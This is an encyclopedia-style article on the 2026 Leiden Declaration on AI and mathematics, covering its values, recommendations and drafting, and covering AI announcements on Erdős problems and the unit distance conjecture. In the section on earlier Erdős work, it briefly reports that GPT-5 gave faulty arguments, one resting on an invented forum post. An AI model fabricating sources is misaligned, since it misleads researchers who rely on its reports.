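# The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics

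## What the declaration says

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is a public statement on how artificial intelligence (AI) is changing mathematical research, and on what mathematicians, their institutions, governments and AI companies should do about it. It grew out of a workshop in the Dutch city of Leiden in September 2025. Sixteen researchers, most of them mathematicians or computer scientists, published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which brings together national mathematical communities worldwide and awards the Fields Medal, endorsed it the same day. In *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, the union's secretary general, Christoph Sorger (2026), described it as a balanced contribution to a discussion that had only just begun. More than 130 people had signed the declaration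 by the time it was published, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is eleven pages long. It contains a preamble, five values it describes as characteristic of mathematical research, five threats to those values, 23 recommendations, and a separate call to industry. The declaration is written from the standpoint of research, but it says that much of the text applies equally to teaching, publishing, funding and science policy. It also places itself alongside older voluntary codes for scientists, including the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, a statement on how institutions should judge scientific work.

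### Basic concepts

A proof is an argument that establishes a mathematical statement with certainty from accepted assumptions. For example, two odd numbers always add up to an even one. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, for whole numbers *a* and *b*, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is a multiple of two. This proof covers every pair of odd numbers, which testing examples could never do. It also shows why the sum is even, since the two leftover ones combine into a pair. Proofs in current research can run to hundreds of pages, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

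Nobody can check everything they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians have long managed it through peer review, in which a journal sends a submitted paper to other experts, called referees, who look for errors and judge whether the result is worth publishing. Since this can take months or years, most mathematicians first release their work as a preprint, a paper made public before referees have checked it, usually on the server arXiv. Almost every modern mathematics paper is free to read there, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

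A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including mathematical arguments. Its output can have the vocabulary and layout of a professional paper even when the reasoning is wrong. This matters for review because a referee could take a human author's fluent use of a difficult theory as some evidence that the author understood it.

Mathematicians can also check a proof by formalizing it, which means rewriting the statement and its proof in a computer language strict enough for a program, called a proof assistant, to check every step. The proof assistant they use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly a specification, and its proof is a program that meets that specification. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small trusted component,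 the kernel, checks the finished program and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Users usually build on Mathlib, a shared public library of formalized mathematics, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes as the work of hundreds of people over several years.

Lean certifies a proof only relative to the statement as written, so a mathematician must still judge whether that statement is the intended one (*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, 2026). This limit comes up often in the debate over AI. For example, if someone formalizes a theorem about prime numbers but mistypes the definition so that no number satisfies it, every claim about "all primes" becomes true because there are no primes to violate it, and Lean will accept the proof. The kernel can also have faults. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean*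 (2026) mentions a soundness bug, an error that could let a false proof through. The post advises treating Lean code as an important signal, and testing it further before trusting it if an AI system wrote it.

### Five values and five threats

The declaration's two lists each have five numbered items. The declaration states that recent AI developments threaten each of the values, often affecting students and early-career mathematicians most. Read as pairs, the items match closely for credit and evaluation and more loosely elsewhere.

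The Leiden Declaration says that proofs confer the highest degree of certainty on their conclusions and also convey why those conclusions are true. It warns of automated techniques that produce plausible but unreliable arguments, hard to tell from correct ones, at a rate that strains peer review. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, said in the press release that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and that other people build on them once they enter the literature (reprinted in Silicon Reckoner, 2026, the newsletter of co-author Michael Harris).

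The declaration extends its warning to formalizations, anticipating the reply that AI-written proofs should go through Lean. It locates the difficulty in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians have come to trust a proof that compiles against Mathlib at least as much as the strictest peer review. The essay also makes that confidence conditional on the code representing the problem faithfully, so the two positions are closer than they look. Formalization greatly reduces what a referee must check, from the whole argument to the statement and the definitions under it. It does much less for understanding, because a certificate that every step is valid may not show any reader why the theorem is true.

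**Credit.** Results belong to specific authors, who take credit for them and are responsible for their correctness. Under the corresponding threat, the declaration complains that models trained on published mathematics often return results without properly citing the human work they draw on. It also complains that companies obtained training data by exploiting licences and access arrangements that nobody made with AI in mind, or by violating copyright outright. Fixing one problem would not fix the other. For example, a model trained only on licensed papers might still cite nothing. On missing citations, Sorger reads the declaration as placing a heavier duty on human authors who use such models, who must find and name the sources the models left out.

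**Transparency.** The value is that anyone should be able to verify a mathematical argument independently, and that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it. The threat, as the press release summarizes it, is that mathematicians will come to depend on the newest commercial models and expensive computing to produce competitive results. This is the loosest of the pairings, because the threat concerns finding proofs rather than reading them. A proof found by a closed model can still be written out so that any trained reader can check it without knowing how the model works.

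The people involved have described this threat in different ways. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* labels it "Dependence and inequality", while the press release describes it as dependence on AI for results to count as significant. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the working group, gave a different list to Cursor, his university's news site. In *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, the five shared concerns include lack of transparency about methods as well as dependence and inequality, but not exaggerated publicity. The declaration itself mentions "transparency" and "independent verifiability" under the first threat, unreliable proofs.

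The worry has some basis even if the pairing is loose. Portegies's example, reported by Scientific American, is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but a peer-reviewed journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later. In the meantime, mathematicians could read the solutions but could not study or rebuild the system that found them. Verification may also be coming to depend on companies' AI systems. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model formally verify a paper. Lean is free, but the practical way to translate a long paper into it is now a commercial product. Sorger considers uneven access one of the two most important points in the declaration, because it could open gaps between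 countries, between institutions and even within a single department.

**Evaluation.** Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. The declaration warns of press releases and blog posts that publicize results before they have been scrutinized, overstating what AI has done and understating the human contribution. This would be a problem even if every announced proof were correct, because referees can find errors in a proof but don't review claims about its importance in newspapers. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who took no part in the drafting, told Gizmodo that AI start-ups rush out results that are mostly correct and "also not very interesting".

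The last value, autonomy, covers the understanding and judgment that mathematicians build up by choosing their own questions. The threat is that technical feasibility or commercial interest will determine those questions instead. As Scientific American explains the concern, companies may favour problems that show off a model but matter little to mathematics. Sorger worries that mathematicians may also drift, without any pressure from a company, towards fields where the tools work well. Independent funding helps against the first problem but would do less against the second, since a researcher with a public grant has the same reasons to work where results come quickly.

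The press release lists warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage "on top of" the five threats. None of the numbered values corresponds to these concerns. The values section does end with a sentence on mathematicians' duty to care for other people and the environment, but they have that duty as inhabitants of the world, whether or not proof, credit and autonomy are safe.

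### The recommendations

Of the 23 recommendations, eleven address individual mathematicians, eight address organisations and non-profit funders, and four address policymakers.

The advice to individuals is the most practical. It asks them to disclose the automated tools they use, which Leiden University takes to include prompts and methods as well as the model's name. It also asks them to support the needs of reviewing (2), adhere to the principles of open science (3), retain responsibility for correctness (4), affirm the humanity of authorship (5) and put effort into proper attribution (6). The numbering is from the Fields Institute's panel series *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration*. Under item 5, an AI system counts as a tool and never as an author. Sorger connects this item with the habit of presenting a theorem as the autonomous work of a company or a model and leaving out the people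 involved.

Several of these are concrete enough for a reader to check, such as whether a paper contains a statement on AI use. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden and one of the sixteen authors, told Gizmodo that disclosure might be the easiest item to put into practice. Responsibility for correctness is also concrete, because an author whose theorem turns out to be false cannot blame the software. The requests to stay informed about new technology and to take part in public debate are so general that hardly anyone could be said to have broken them. Item 11, on evaluating the ethical consequences of one's work and acting accordingly, is also general, but it may demand the most of mathematicians, since the press release takes it as far as withdrawing from harmful work. Mathematicians must judge for themselves what is harmful.

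The Leiden Declaration advises universities, learned societies, journals and funders to plan strategically for AI and to adopt policies on authorship, peer review and intellectual property, while maintaining standards of rigour and protecting authors' rights. Because a single researcher is the weaker party when negotiating with a large technology company, it recommends that institutions provide access to legal representation and help develop codes of professional practice for work with industry. It also asks funding agencies to take its values into account when they evaluate proposals.

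The Leiden Declaration calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and invest in public alternatives to commercial technology, so that control does not concentrate in private hands. According to Sorger's summary, it also advises institutions and policymakers to resist exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Regulating the industry is a far broader request than funding public computing, which a ministry can budget for. Ochigame told Gizmodo that such rules "affect so much more than mathematics". Mathematicians would be one of many groups involved in writing them.

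The call to industry is not included in the count of 23. The working group asks that collaborations with companies meet the standards expected of academic research. Ochigame considers this the most crucial part of the document because, he told Scientific American, mathematicians who never meant to contribute to AI development find their work used for it without their consent. The IMU endorses the declaration but is more cautious on this point. Sorger, its secretary general, calls it unrealistic to pretend that every useful partnership will be as open as academic work, and wants mathematicians to enter such partnerships with support and a clear view of the trade-offs. Read strictly, the call would exclude some collaborations that he expects to go ahead. Participants in those collaborations would have to rely on the legal help and the codes of practice for protection.

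### What the text does not do

The declaration bans nothing, and its preamble leaves mathematicians to choose whether and how to adopt AI. Its supporters have chosen very differently. In the press release, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, a central contributor to Lean, praises the declaration as help in deciding "how, when, and whether" to engage with the new technologies. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who thinks about his mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can, also praises it there. A stricter document in either direction would probably have lost the support of one of them.

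The declaration has no enforcement mechanism. Signatories add their names to a public list, and according to the Leiden Declaration's *About this website*, the affiliations listed there identify them without committing their employers. The IMU's endorsement does not make the recommendations binding either, and Sorger does not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. Only bodies that can attach consequences to the recommendations can give them force. A journal can refuse a paper that lacks a disclosure statement, for example, and a funder can write the declaration's values into its criteria. These bodies will also have to supply the detail. The organisers at the Fields Institute note that the recommendations stand "at the level of principle", and that their meaning for referee reports, co-authored papers and classroom protocols still has to be worked out.

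The declaration reflects AI technology and mathematical practice as of May 2026, the month in which OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. By 27 November, Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft for discussion among Dutch mathematicians, could add the Navier–Stokes problems and the Riemann hypothesis to the long-standing questions resolved with substantial help from AI. They adopt the mathematician Terence Tao's idea that mathematics is moving from proof scarcity to proof abundance.

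Improvements in AI weaken some parts of the declaration more than others. Its description of "current automated techniques" as sources of plausible but unreliable arguments becomes less accurate as systems improve. The pressure on referees may remain even if error rates fall, because someone still has to read large numbers of correct proofs and decide which ones matter. The recommendation that authors retain responsibility for correctness depends even less on how often the models fail. Brune and van Erven, writing after the autumn's results, still insist that understanding a result and vouching for it must remain human tasks.

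## How the declaration was written

The idea of a joint document on AI came up in a Cambridge pub during a conference. Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Rodrigo Ochigame realised that they would all be at a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. According to Cursor, they decided to hold sessions there for the wider community to start a draft. Jim Portegies, who later ran the drafting, was not yet involved.

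### The Leiden workshop

The workshop's origins go back to 2022, when the Fields Institute in Toronto held a symposium in honour of Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist who had won the Fields Medal in 2018. Venkatesh asked that the symposium address the automation of mathematics rather than his own results. The institute invited Ochigame, who had until then written about AI but not about mathematics, to respond to an essay by Venkatesh on the subject. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, Ochigame recalls meeting lifelong researchers there who sat around the coffee table asking what it is that they do.

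Venkatesh and Ochigame organised the Leiden workshop, "Mechanization and Mathematical Research", with the AI researcher Mateja Jamnik, the mathematician Lenny Taelman and Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative. It ran from 15 to 19 September 2025 at the Lorentz Center at Leiden University. The call for participants, *Workshop: Mechanisation and Mathematical Research* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2025), listed 23 people who had already accepted, two of them from AI companies (Google DeepMind and Mistral AI). It offered another 25 to 30 places by application and encouraged junior mathematicians in particular to apply. About sixty people from ten countries took part, including philosophers, historians and social scientists.

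Participants wrote questions on post-it notes, which the organisers sorted into topics for small discussion groups. The discussions did not produce agreement. Ochigame says some participants were eager for computers to take over the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those tasks were part of the craft of mathematics.

Several of the declaration's themes had already come up in the talks. Breman (2025), in *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"*, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College imagined a future in which machines prove the Riemann hypothesis on their own. Journal editors replied that they were already receiving many papers that claimed to prove it with the help of language models. Months before the drafting ended, editors were therefore experiencing the pressure on peer review that the declaration warns about. Harris argued in his talk that Silicon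 Valley makes its money from human experience. He then handed round home-made quince paste and asked whether there is still a point in making it if you can buy it in a shop.

On the last morning Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had not signed the declaration by the end of July 2026, lectured on whether mathematics would exist in 2035. According to Breman, the final round of group discussions that followed produced recommendations to separate the interests of mathematicians from those of companies, to emphasise open-source software, to set an agenda with politicians, to include the Global South and to update software licences. The participants also formed a committee to write a "Leiden Declaration", with Portegies, Ochigame and Harris as coordinators.

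The final text gives some of these points more weight than others. It discusses corporate interests and public policy at length. It does not mention the Global South, although it does describe the disadvantage of researchers who lack access to the technology. All sixteen members of the working group were at universities in Europe or the United States, six of them in the Netherlands, so none was based in the Global South.

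The workshop closed that afternoon with a public symposium chaired by Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist and former Dutch education minister. One speaker, Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind, had led the development of AlphaProof. He said it works so well because of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying things and receiving a reward when they succeed. Lean checks AlphaProof's attempts. Hubert called reinforcement learning at very large scale a proven recipe for superintelligence.

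The declaration's call to industry explains why companies find mathematics so attractive, and its explanation is close to Hubert's. Because a program can check formalized proofs, developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results as feedback in training. The working group adds that this strategy often rests on the assumption that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general. Ochigame, who had followed the subject for years, says that the commercial interests behind these models were among the things the organisers themselves learned about at the workshop.

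### Eight months of drafting

Harris announced the project in his newsletter on 28 October 2025. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) writes that sixteen participants began work on the draft at the end of the workshop week. Portegies says in the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Jim Portegies* that a large part of the workshop's participants helped to develop the document. The declaration's website also refers to an "open working group". The two accounts are compatible if the sixteen wrote the text and others joined them for parts of the work.

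The sixteen had very different relationships with AI. Portegies develops software that helps students write proofs and designs algorithms that imitate how people learn mathematics. Jarod Alper of the University of Washington lists Google DeepMind as a second affiliation. Harris, by contrast, wrote in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a summer 2026 post on Silicon Reckoner, that formalizing mathematical research is almost always "stultifying and a waste of time". He had considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future papers.

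Portegies looked for overlap between the members' views, and at times doubted there was enough. He told the Lorentz Center that he had wondered whether the group should settle for a descriptive document, which would explain AI in mathematics in detail but recommend nothing. This was one of several options for the text's scope, and Harris reports in Silicon Reckoner (2026) that discussing them at length delayed the work. A descriptive document would have been much easier to agree on, but it would have given journals, funders and learned societies no recommendations to adopt. According to Portegies, the group included recommendations because of its sense of urgency. The final text describes the values and threats first, then gives the recommendations.

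Ochigame has described the group's consensus in two ways. Leiden University quotes Ochigame as saying that the group reached consensus on the main points. Ochigame told Gizmodo that they had decided to publish only once they reached full consensus, after debating every point in detail. The members may all have accepted the final wording while still disagreeing about lesser matters. Under a rule of full consensus, any one of the sixteen could have held up the text. Ochigame told Scientific American that no other writing process had involved so much debate for such a short document.

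The effects are easiest to see in the passages on formal proofs. The declaration advises mathematicians to help their reviewers by providing formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", and it suggests that organisations insist on formal verification "when appropriate". A Lean enthusiast can accept both sentences, and so can Harris, who presumably thinks formal proofs are seldom appropriate. Similarly, the declaration asks mathematicians to consider which tools to use, "or whether to use them at all". This wording made a single text possible, but it leaves journal editors to decide when a formal proof is appropriate, which the authors disagreed about.

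Karthik Ganapathy, a co-author at the University of California, San Diego, describes the declaration as "minimal baselines for scientific integrity" in the university's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics*. This description fits the items on disclosure and responsibility for errors, but not the whole document. The declaration also demands that governments regulate the AI industry and asks companies to respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about corporate policy, and it qualifies neither point. The sixteen seem to have found it easier to agree about AI companies than about AI tools.

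The search for overlap also left some concerns out of the declaration. In Silicon Reckoner's *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Harris takes a sentence by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang as a list of at least some of the concerns behind the declaration. The declaration raises several similar concerns, including the use of other people's intellectual property, misinformation and the waste of natural resources. It does not include Chiang's objections that language models rely on exploited labour and stunt students' cognitive development, so an author's reasons for writing it could go well beyond what it contains.

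Consensus within the working group is weaker evidence of what mathematicians in general think, because the members had all attended the same workshop and volunteered to write a statement of principles. Someone who thought such a statement unnecessary had little reason to join. Outside feedback partly made up for this. The group circulated an early draft, went through several versions and thanks "the many members of the mathematical community" who commented. It does not name them or record what it changed in response, so it is hard to judge how much the comments altered the text.

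The group had hoped to finish before the tulips bloomed, and some members signed off their emails with pictures of tulips. They missed the deadline, but the tulip became the declaration's logo. Sorger's editorial in the International Mathematical Union's *IMU News 137* (2026) gives the drafting time as six months, whereas the declaration and Harris both give eight, which fits the dates better.

### The organisers' own paper

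While the working group was drafting the declaration, the five organisers of the workshop published their own conclusions in March 2026. Their paper, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), makes one main recommendation on each of five themes: values, practice, teaching, technology and ethics. Jamnik and Ochigame worked on both documents.

The paper sets out what the declaration was meant to do. In it, the organisers recommend that the community develop "a living statement of ethical principles" to guide mathematicians in their dealings with AI systems and developers, and add that a group at the workshop had started work on one. They wanted the statement to be non-binding and based on wide consultation. It might cover attribution, the disclosure of computing resources and training data, the licensing of preprints and proof libraries, and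 a code of conduct for using AI.

Their model for this was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to handle the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The comparison is helpful for consultation but weaker for power, since the scientists at Asilomar could restrain research that they and their colleagues were doing themselves. Mathematicians don't train the largest AI models, and the declaration concedes that they have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their standing in academic and public policy.

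Both texts identify many of the same problems. The organisers warn that mathematics could lose its intellectual autonomy to commercial interests, that companies are not open about how they train their systems on mathematicians' work, that AI-generated papers add to the strain on publishing, and that unequal access to computing will distort competition. They also raise concerns about AI's energy demands. Both texts support public or academic alternatives to the companies' technology.

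The organisers report that participants disagreed about basic matters, with some wanting a greater role for formal proofs in research and teaching and others wanting the opposite. They advise caution towards "simplistic generalizations about the values of mathematicians". But about ten weeks later, the declaration opened with a numbered list of five such values. The working group qualifies the list slightly, calling them "what we take to be" characteristic values and presenting them as some among others. A statement of principles can hardly do without such a list, because its recommendations need a basis. Still, the organisers' caution is a good reason not to read the five values as a finding about what mathematicians believe.

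The paper has a section on teaching, but the declaration makes no recommendation on it. Commelin and colleagues want universities to review their curricula, for both students and doctoral candidates, to put more weight on posing problems, communicating ideas and criticising purported arguments, and they want students to have a say in this. They also propose benchmarks owned by the mathematical community, which would be sets of problems for testing AI systems on tasks mathematicians care about. Finally, they propose better rules for running formal proof libraries, including licences that protect the libraries from unrestricted commercial use without attribution. The declaration criticises companies for training models on such libraries, but its advice on licensing mainly concerns agreements between authors and publishers.

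The organisers also ask what would count as a mathematical discovery if computers could do most of the day-to-day work of research. They suggest it might be a formal proof, an important conjecture or an explanatory argument, but do not choose between them. The working group wrote rules for mathematics as it is now organised, covering papers, referees and human authors. This makes the declaration far more usable for a journal that needs a policy this year, but also ties it more closely to present arrangements. The organisers' question became more pressing later in 2026, as AI systems began to settle famous problems.

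The declaration contains much that the paper does not, including items on human authorship and legal support. In it, the organisers also insist that press releases cannot replace peer review and ask that nobody use published work as training data without consent. They do not mention warfare or mass surveillance, nor do they call on governments to regulate the industry.

The organisers had asked for a living statement, which they thought would need continuing governance, ideally by professional societies, so that it could adapt. The declaration has no procedure for revision. The working group instead encourages professional organisations to endorse it and add their own provisions. Keeping it current therefore falls to many organisations, which may well update it in different directions.

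### Earlier codes

According to Scientific American, the working group modelled its statement on existing documents about open science and data management. The preamble names the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), the UNESCO Recommendation on Open Science, the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists and the UK Universal Ethical Code for Scientists.

The declaration borrows most clearly from open science, the movement to make research transparent and accessible to everyone. It recommends that authors include a section on tools and computing resources in their papers. It does not prescribe the contents of that section, but refers authors to the spirit of the UNESCO recommendation on open science and to the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The declaration cites the UNESCO text again in a separate recommendation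 to adhere to open science.

These principles are easier to apply to some parts of AI-assisted mathematics than to others. An author can deposit a Lean file or a record of prompts where anyone can find and reuse it, but cannot make a company's closed model accessible, and may not even be able to run the same version a year later. Open science in this sense therefore gives readers a good account of what the author did, but limited information about how the result came about.

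DORA's influence is less direct, since none of the declaration's recommendations cites it. Both documents address incentives. The working group fears that hiring committees and funders will start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would be another case of judging research by something other than its merit. Both documents also have separate recommendations for funders, institutions and individual researchers, and both invite people to sign. The two ethical codes deal with the conduct of scientists generally, and the declaration's advice to withdraw from harmful work continues that tradition.

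### Endorsement and release

In March 2022, the IMU signed DORA, an outside declaration, on the recommendation of its Committee on Electronic Information and Communication, now the Committee on Publishing (Holden, 2022, *The IMU signs the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA)*). The Leiden declaration took a similar route through the IMU. The Committee on Publishing and the Executive Committee followed the drafting closely. Harris reports that the Committee on Publishing endorsed the declaration first, followed by the union as a whole.

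The committee had its own reasons to be interested, having worked in 2025 with the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics on joint recommendations for detecting and combating fraudulent publishing. The International Mathematical Union lists these in *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*. The committee's chair, Ilka Agricola, had similar concerns about AI. In the press release she acknowledges that it offers fantastic possibilities as an honestly used research assistant, but she calls the far larger part of what is going on "a total mess where science itself is under attack", which is harsher than anything in the declaration.

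Sorger told the IMU's adhering organisations, through which countries belong to the union, about the endorsement in a circular on 2 June. The decision had already been made, so the endorsement reflects the leadership's view rather than a poll of members. In his editorial, Sorger hoped that it would prompt further discussion across different areas of mathematics and in different parts of the world, which the small, mostly north-western European group of authors could not have provided alone. Harris later called any endorsement of the declaration a political decision, in the sense that people make it by asking whether the text fits their values, not by deducing it from axioms.

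Leiden University published its version of the press release at 10 a.m. on 2 June, and other outlets could publish from noon. The two versions differ slightly. The general release opens with the question of what happens when a proof comes from a proprietary model that academic researchers cannot access, and in it Ochigame cites OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Leiden's version opens with a question about an algorithm that no one fully understands.

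## OpenAI's announcements on Erdős problems

The fourth threat in the Leiden Declaration is publicity that comes before scrutiny. The working group complains that such publicity follows "market timelines", often comes without a research paper, and presents success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a commercial product's general reasoning ability.

By the time the declaration appeared, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made two widely reported announcements about problems posed by Paul Erdős, and its staff had withdrawn one of them. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which listed 565 solved and 652 open problems when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* appeared in 2026. The problems range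 from minor puzzles to central questions, so the significance of an AI system solving one depends on which problem it is. The site lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution, so some problems listed as open may already have been solved.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

In the autumn of 2025, researchers used GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, to look for existing solutions to problems that Bloom listed as open. Their first success was problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed it in a 100-page paper alongside many other problems. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, so checking them by hand would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

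*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes this search and harder ones in detail. The answer to problem 515 followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. The answer to problem 1043 was in a brief side comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated.

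The mathematician Mark Sellke posted on social media that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he personally did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised, as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025).

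Sellke's wording was true but easy to misread, while Weil's was false. The Decoder pointed out that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions". The episode closely matches the fourth threat. The posts came out about a month before the paper that describes the searches, and they credited the model with ten solutions it had only located, leaving out the people who had worked them out decades earlier. They also drew attention away from the model's useful ability to find existing results, which mathematicians often struggle to do in fields whose vocabulary they don't know.

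Experts can make the same mistake in good faith. In the November paper, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. GPT-5 first produced several faulty arguments, one of which rested on an invented forum post. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, had published the same proof almost three years earlier. Checking the proof line by line would not have revealed this. A new query to GPT-5 Pro then found Alon's paper.

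### The solutions of early 2026

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before dropping out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it the problems were unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

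By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns divisibility. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, and Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, a formalization tool from the start-up Harmonic. Both checks were necessary, because formalizing the proof for problem 333 would have shown whether it was valid, but not that the result was almost fifty years old.

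In the same month, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 open problems with the company's Gemini model. According to Quanta Magazine, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 out of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Unlike Weil's post, these announcements separated new solutions from old ones and, in May, included the number of failures.

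The most significant solution of these months came from Price. In April, without knowing the problem's history, he gave problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős measured such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every number *a* in it. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that this sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

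Price made his conversation public, and a reader copied the prompt into an online discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In the prompt, Price told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its creativity, and asked for a complete proof or disproof. The model then worked for just over 80 minutes.

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) developed the output into a general method. The method can be described as starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by randomly chosen factors, which produces a chain such as 1, 2, 6, 30. Every number in the chain divides the next, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of the chain passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the factors are chosen with weights from a standard formula in number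 theory, the chance of passing through a large number *a* is very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which is what *a* contributes to Erdős's sum. The sum for a set of large numbers is therefore at most slightly more than 1. Earlier researchers had in effect used a different chain, which always removes the largest prime factor.

Price could not judge the proof himself, so he sent it to Barreto, who alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao shortened the proof, and the company Math Inc. formalized a version in Lean. The resulting paper, by eight authors including Price, states that an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro generated the initial proof (with a link to the conversation) and that the human authors produced and reviewed the final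 one.

This is close to what the declaration asks of mathematicians, although the press reported the result before the paper came out. The original conversation was public from the start, and the experts did not overstate their findings. Tao thought that earlier researchers had taken "a slight wrong turn at move one" and that the problem was perhaps easier than people had expected. He considered it too early to judge the method's long-term significance.

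### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which dates from a 1946 paper by Erdős. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, so all 3 pairs count. Four points give at most 5 pairs, which happens when they form two equilateral triangles sharing a side, so that only the two far corners are not at distance 1. Seven points give 12 pairs if they are the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, because the centre is at distance 1 from all six corners and the hexagon has six sides.

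Mathematicians want to know how fast the maximum grows as *n* grows. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős showed that a grid with well-chosen spacing gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, for a constant *c*. This exponent approaches 1 because log log *n* grows without limit, although extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the maximum is *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

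Erdős also proved that the number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(3/2). His proof uses the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so no two points can both be at distance 1 from the same three points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, which is still the best known.

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many *n* for which some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1. For large enough *n*, this is more than the conjecture allows, however small δ is. The original proof did not give a value for δ. A simplified version gave about 6 × 10^−38. With δ that small, *n* would need roughly 5 × 10^36 digits before the bound guaranteed even the 2*n* pairs of an ordinary grid. Sawin (2026) raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*.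 The true exponent lies between 1.014 and 1.333.

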